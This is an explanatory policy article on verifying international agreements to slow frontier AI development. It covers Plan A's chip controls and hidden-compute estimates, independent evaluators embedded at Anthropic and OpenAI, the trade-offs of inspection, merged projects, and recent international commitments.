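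Inspections can fail even with good instruments, as they did in Iraq. In the 1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared at its Tuwaitha research centre. Iraq was also secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at the same site. The inspectors' job was to account for the declared material, and they did not discover the programme until 1991, when Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War gave them much wider powers. In 1997, the agency adopted an additional protocol that gives inspectors more information and access in countries that accept it.

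An AI agreement limited to declared data centres would have the same weakness. Baker and colleagues suggest checking building designs, as the agency does, which could reveal hidden rooms, and also inspecting suspicious sites elsewhere.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is the most detailed public account of how a slowdown might work. It presents its proposal, Plan A, as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under the plan, the United States and China agree to prevent a rapid intelligence explosion, pause in the mid-2030s at roughly the level of the best human experts, and delay superintelligence until 2040.

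In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a contributor to the plan explains its checks. The two countries would take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can audit. Developers could build more capable systems only up to an agreed ceiling, which both countries would raise at the same time. Companies would also publish their research. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, told Axios in *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights".

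In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo describes how the countries would enforce the agreement. New chips could require a regular code from the rival country and stop working without it. Each country could also build its new data centres abroad, where the other could seize them. In his example, the United States builds in Mongolia and China builds in Canada. If the agreement collapsed, each side could destroy the other's new computers, leaving both with about as much computing power as they had at the start.

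Kokotajlo thinks this would be less likely to start a war than firing missiles at data centres near Washington. It would also harm whichever country did it first, since the other side would probably do the same. That should discourage a country from threatening it in a minor trade dispute, but it might also make a country hesitate when its rival was cheating.

*Additional research for Plan A* reports another criticism of the plan. The researcher Tom Davidson says it adds "dry tinder", meaning large numbers of computers that developers could quickly turn to dangerous research if the rules broke down. The plan relies heavily on the threat of destroying new computers to prevent this.

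Kokotajlo has since said that the United States should probably begin with domestic rules. One would require companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and 20% for research and training, compared with perhaps half for each now. He thinks this would be fairly easy to check and might slow progress by 25% to 50%. He also thinks it would slow China, because Chinese developers copy so much from American ones.

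### How much could stay hidden, and for how long

Plan A gives an 80% confidence interval of 0.1% to 1.4% for the share of the world's AI computing power that China could secretly divert if it began a year before the agreement. The estimate assumes that the United States never gets unambiguous evidence of cheating. A reader commenting on *Additional research for Plan A* gives the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone finds the project later. That is more than the million or so chips that Koopmanschap and Barten think are unaccounted for today, because the plan forecasts far more chips worldwide by then.

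Astral Codex Ten reports the group's calculation that a project with 1.5% of the world's computing power would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The result depends on how strongly computing power affects the speed of progress. For example, if a project with all the world's AI chips would need one year, a project with 1.5% of them would need 67 years when speed is proportional to computing power, but only about eight when speed grows with its square root.

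Kokotajlo argues that people who fear small hidden projects should be even more worried about large ones. If 100,000 chips were enough to reach superintelligence in two years, today's leading companies could probably do it in months. This is a good argument for acting soon, but it is less reassuring once an agreement is in force, because a hidden project would keep going while the large ones held back.

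Openness could also help a cheat, since a hidden project could use any published method. Plan A tries to limit this by slowing research into better methods and letting most progress come from additional computers, which are harder to copy. But in a discussion of *AI 2040*, one critic predicted that researchers would probably find and publish a method efficient enough to run a superhuman system on modest hardware. Counting chips would then no longer work as a safeguard, though the plan's authors think such a discovery is less likely.

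The estimates also assume an early start. *Additional research for Plan A* says that hidden projects look manageable if the agreement begins a year before AI can automate coding, and much more worrying if it begins during an intelligence explosion. In July, Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that his median estimate for when AI research would be fully automated was the end of 2028. In their November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The best time to start may therefore already be here. Plan A's authors give it, or something like it, only a 5% to 20% chance of happening.

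### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators now work inside two leading companies, where they can learn things that satellites can't show. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that staff from METR, which had already reviewed several of the company's risk reports, would get access much like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

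According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic can remove information from METR's reports only if it falls into narrow categories set in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR can tell the public whether it thinks a removal was justified.

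In November, OpenAI announced a similar arrangement with four organisations, each of which works within an agreed scope (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| What they may see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams can see | What falls within each organisation's agreed scope |
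| What they may publish | Their own findings, with no company veto | Their own findings |
| What the company may withhold | Information in the agreed categories | Confidential information; it can also ask for delays |

Delays in detecting hidden projects could matter for any future agreement to slow down, since such an agreement can last only if rivals learn of cheating soon enough.

In its first report under the new access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was able to publish its main conclusions about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could not discuss. A rival therefore learned that Anthropic was speeding up but had to trust METR's reading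 of the evidence, much of which METR thought was open to several interpretations.

SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to the company to be a meaningful check on it. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges also points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but banks can't remove those examiners.

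METR's findings still have some value despite these objections, since an evaluator without legal powers can report what it sees. The objections matter more if rivals are supposed to slow down because of the findings. A rival would want to know that the evaluators could see everything relevant and would stay even if they found something embarrassing. American developers would want the same assurance about their Chinese rivals, but neither arrangement covers them.

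How often auditors visit matters too. Kokotajlo warns that a company visited once a month could wait for the auditors to leave and then do as it liked for weeks. He also thinks a small team might mistake dangerous work for harmless safety research. He proposes publishing research logs as the work happens, so that rivals and outside experts can check them too.

### What an inspection can give away

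A developer may refuse inspection because it fears theft. A model's weights are easier to protect than an idea. Over a connection limited to 1,000 bits a second, copying a model with a trillion one-byte parameters would take about 250 years, while sending a page explaining a new training method would take less than half a minute.

Inspection can also show rivals how close the race is, which may tempt them to take more risks. To reduce this danger, inspectors could report only whether a developer had kept to an agreed limit. This works for a limit on computing power. It is harder for a limit on capability, because rivals can infer roughly where a developer stands from a report that it has nearly reached the limit.

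Inspectors who report very little may give false confidence. If governments hear only that a developer has complied, they can't judge whether the inspectors looked in the right places. The agency's inspectors in Iraq correctly accounted for the material they were shown, but they weren't shown everything. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Akash Wasil and colleagues recommend that researchers test a verification system by trying to cheat it. Governments could run such tests before relying on an agreement and repeat them as ways of hiding projects improve.

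### Merging projects

Rivals could avoid some of these problems by merging into a single project. They would no longer need to race each other, and they could pool their evidence about safety. In the earlier example of five projects judging the same danger, a merger would cut the chance of an unsafe launch from 41% to 10%.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers what should happen if the American government took direct control of developing AGI. It recommends continually assessing whether the project is on course to control systems smarter than people, and keeping the option to turn back. Staff would have to report to senior officials at regular intervals and whenever the project's computing power passed certain levels.

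A national project would end the race between American companies but not the race with China. It might make that race worse if China saw it as an attempt to win. It would also put the most powerful systems under a few officials, with no independent competitor to expose their mistakes. Kokotajlo opposes such a monopoly for this reason. Plan A lets several companies in several countries reach similar levels of capability, which spreads power but leaves more projects to inspect.

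A joint project between the United States and China would let each country see the other's work. One participant in the discussion of *AI 2040* proposed placing Chinese officials and researchers permanently in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones, while restricting what they could publish. Another participant objected that if the researchers discovered a very efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know it and either could use it in secret. A joint project would therefore still need a way to find hidden computers.

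### What governments have agreed so far

International commitments are far weaker than any of these proposals. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

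Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His call is not binding. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) had already listed things such oversight might check, including the computing power developers use, their safety tests and the results. Governments have yet to agree which of these they would let a rival see.
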